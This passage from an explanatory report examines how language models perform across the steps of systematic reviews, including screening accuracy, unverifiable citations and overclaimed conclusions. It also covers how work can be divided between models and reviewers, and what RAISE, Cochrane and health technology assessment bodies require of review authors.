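A system can be accurate in the early steps of a review and still reach the wrong conclusion. One system that Xie and colleagues tested scored 96.2% for its screening decisions, but it listed fewer than half of the articles that the reviewers had included and gave the right direction of effect for only 59.3% of the questions. The screening score was probably high because most records were irrelevant and each correct rejection counted towards it.

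The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which commissions reviews for guideline panels, has tested language models on the background questions in its reviews, such as how a disease develops without treatment. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026) took one such question from each of 25 reviews and put it to early versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Bard or Perplexity. Two specialists compared the answers with those the review teams had written.

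The answers were well organised and contained few factual errors, but the specialists often could not verify the citations. Some answers did not match the human ones at all, while others matched almost completely. Answers about telehealth for women's preventive care and about preparing for joint replacement both scored 4.5 out of 5 for structure and 1 for their match with the review. A poor match was not always a fault, since one specialist found the answer on joint replacement more useful than the review's own. Most answers took between 10 and 60 minutes to check, which would use up much of the time a model saves. The models date from 2023, so newer ones would probably give better citations. However, they also wrote fluent answers that did not match the experts', as GPT-3 had in its summaries of trials.

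### Dividing the work

These results suggest a way to share the work between models, software and people. A model extracts the data and cites the passage behind each value, and a person checks the values on which separate extractions disagree. Statistical software pools the results. Reviewers judge the risk of bias and the certainty of the evidence, using a model's ratings as a second opinion at most. Whoever drafts the conclusion, someone checks it separately against the studies and against the pooled result and its certainty rating. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, a case study of software for infusion pumps, recommends a similar split, in which models do structured tasks that people can easily verify, and experts do the interpretation.

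The final text needs the second check because a misleading summary can pass the first. Suppose a model writes this about the cholera vaccine Shanchol: "Two doses reduce cholera. In a placebo-controlled trial they prevented 76% of cases over two years, and a second large trial also found significant protection."

| Statement | Checked against the trials | Checked against the pooled result and rating |
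|---|---|---|
| Two doses reduce cholera | Both trials support it | Too strong, because moderate certainty calls for "probably" |
| They prevented 76% of cases in one trial | Correct (risk ratio 0.24) | Misleading as a summary, because the pooled figure is 64% (19% to 84%) |
| A second trial found significant protection | Correct (0.55, 0.41 to 0.74) | Hides that protection was only 45%, the inconsistency that lowered the rating |

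A person who followed each citation would approve the whole text, but to match the pooled result, it should read: "Two doses of Shanchol probably reduce cases of cholera over two years, by about 64%, although the true figure could be anywhere between 19% and 84%."

Software could do part of the second check, because GRADE's standard sentences link each rating to a wording. *meta-pipe* includes a step that looks for overclaims of this kind, though its developers have not published a test of it. Such a step would be useful for the agents in *EvidenceAgentBench*, whose wording was often stronger than their own ratings allowed.

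Human checkers are a safeguard, but they can miss a model's errors. Clinicians who checked a model's risk-of-bias ratings left most of its errors in place. It would be safer for reviewers to record their own ratings before seeing the model's, just as EviSearch's verifier answers before it compares answers.

### What official guidance asks for

The main international guidance is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). According to slides presented to the US National Academies, a team from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which reviews research on social policy) and a network for automating reviews began the work. More than 30 authors joined them, and 164 people answered an initial survey. The first version appeared in September 2024. The second, from summer 2025, has three papers, which give recommendations for each role, advice on building and evaluating tools, and advice on choosing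 and using them. The National Academies, which are updating US standards for systematic reviews, held a session on the guidance in April 2026.

Cochrane, Campbell, JBI (an Australian body for evidence-based healthcare) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish reviews, have adopted the aims of RAISE. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out what the four organisations expect of review authors. Authors may use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain accountable for the result, and people must oversee the tool.

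Authors must also declare any use of a tool to make or suggest a judgement. The statement's examples include deciding whether a study is eligible, rating certainty with GRADE and drafting text on the strength of the evidence. For each use, authors should name the tool, its version and its purpose, justify the choice with evidence, describe its limitations and disclose any interest in it. They should make these decisions in the protocol, and may need to test the tool on part of their own review first.

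The statement does not prohibit using a model for any step, including the conclusion, but the evidence it requires is harder to provide for some steps than for others. Authors who want a model to do the first data extraction can cite Gartlehner and colleagues' trial of that method in live reviews, while those who want a model to rate certainty or write the conclusion would have to explain the results of MedEvidence and SciConBench.

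Bodies that advise health systems on which treatments to fund have written less about using AI in reviews. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRs* compares their guidance. IQWiG, in Germany, accepts that validated classifiers may assist with screening titles and abstracts. NICE, in England, recognises that AI tools can classify study designs and prioritise records. The European network EUnetHTA mentions screening platforms but makes no recommendations specific to AI. None of the three has formal recommendations on using AI to extract data or assess risk of bias.

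*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* is the protocol for a study in which Cochrane will compare several AI tools with human-only work in its own reviews. The study borrows its design from drug trials in which investigators can add or drop treatments as results arrive, which suits tools that change every few months. The researchers will measure accuracy, time, the effect of errors and how stable the tools' answers are. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* reports that Cochrane chose those two tools from 48 submissions, without endorsing them.

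The study covers only screening and extraction, so it will not test risk of bias, certainty ratings or conclusions, where models have differed most from experts. It should still fill a gap, since Harasgama and colleagues (2026) found a lack of studies that compare AI approaches for particular steps or test them in practice.

### Faster reviews where none exist

For many questions, an imperfect synthesis may be the only one possible. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* puts the average cost of a review at more than $140,000, which few teams can pay for a rare disease or a new treatment. Models can reduce the work considerably. Of 25 studies in *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?*, 17 found that AI cut the time by more than half. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic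 Phenotyping*, a workflow took 10 hours instead of 116 and was about 92% accurate in screening, extraction and judging the risk of bias.

One compromise in rapid reviews is that a single person often screens the abstracts. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that this carries a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and they suggest that an AI tool acting as a second reviewer could reduce the risk.

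Cochrane replies that many current AI tools do not meet the standards of rigour, transparency and replicability that systematic reviews depend on, and that this risks a surge in "unreliable, biased and low-quality reviews". A generated review can look exactly like a careful one, and where no expert review exists, readers have nothing to compare it with. Without a generated review, a doctor can usually still read the two or three trials that exist, and clinicians did better at this than the best model in MedEvidence's small comparison. The argument for generating reviews quickly is therefore strongest when there are too many trials for a doctor to read.

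Most of the 25 studies measured how long it takes to review abstracts, a step that models do well. A review team could therefore keep the time savings and still use expert judgement to rate the certainty of the evidence for each main outcome. Some questions have no review team, for instance early in an outbreak. A generated synthesis may then be worth publishing if it includes a list of its studies, the extracted numbers and a notice that nobody has rated the certainty of the evidence, so that reviewers can later correct it instead of starting again.
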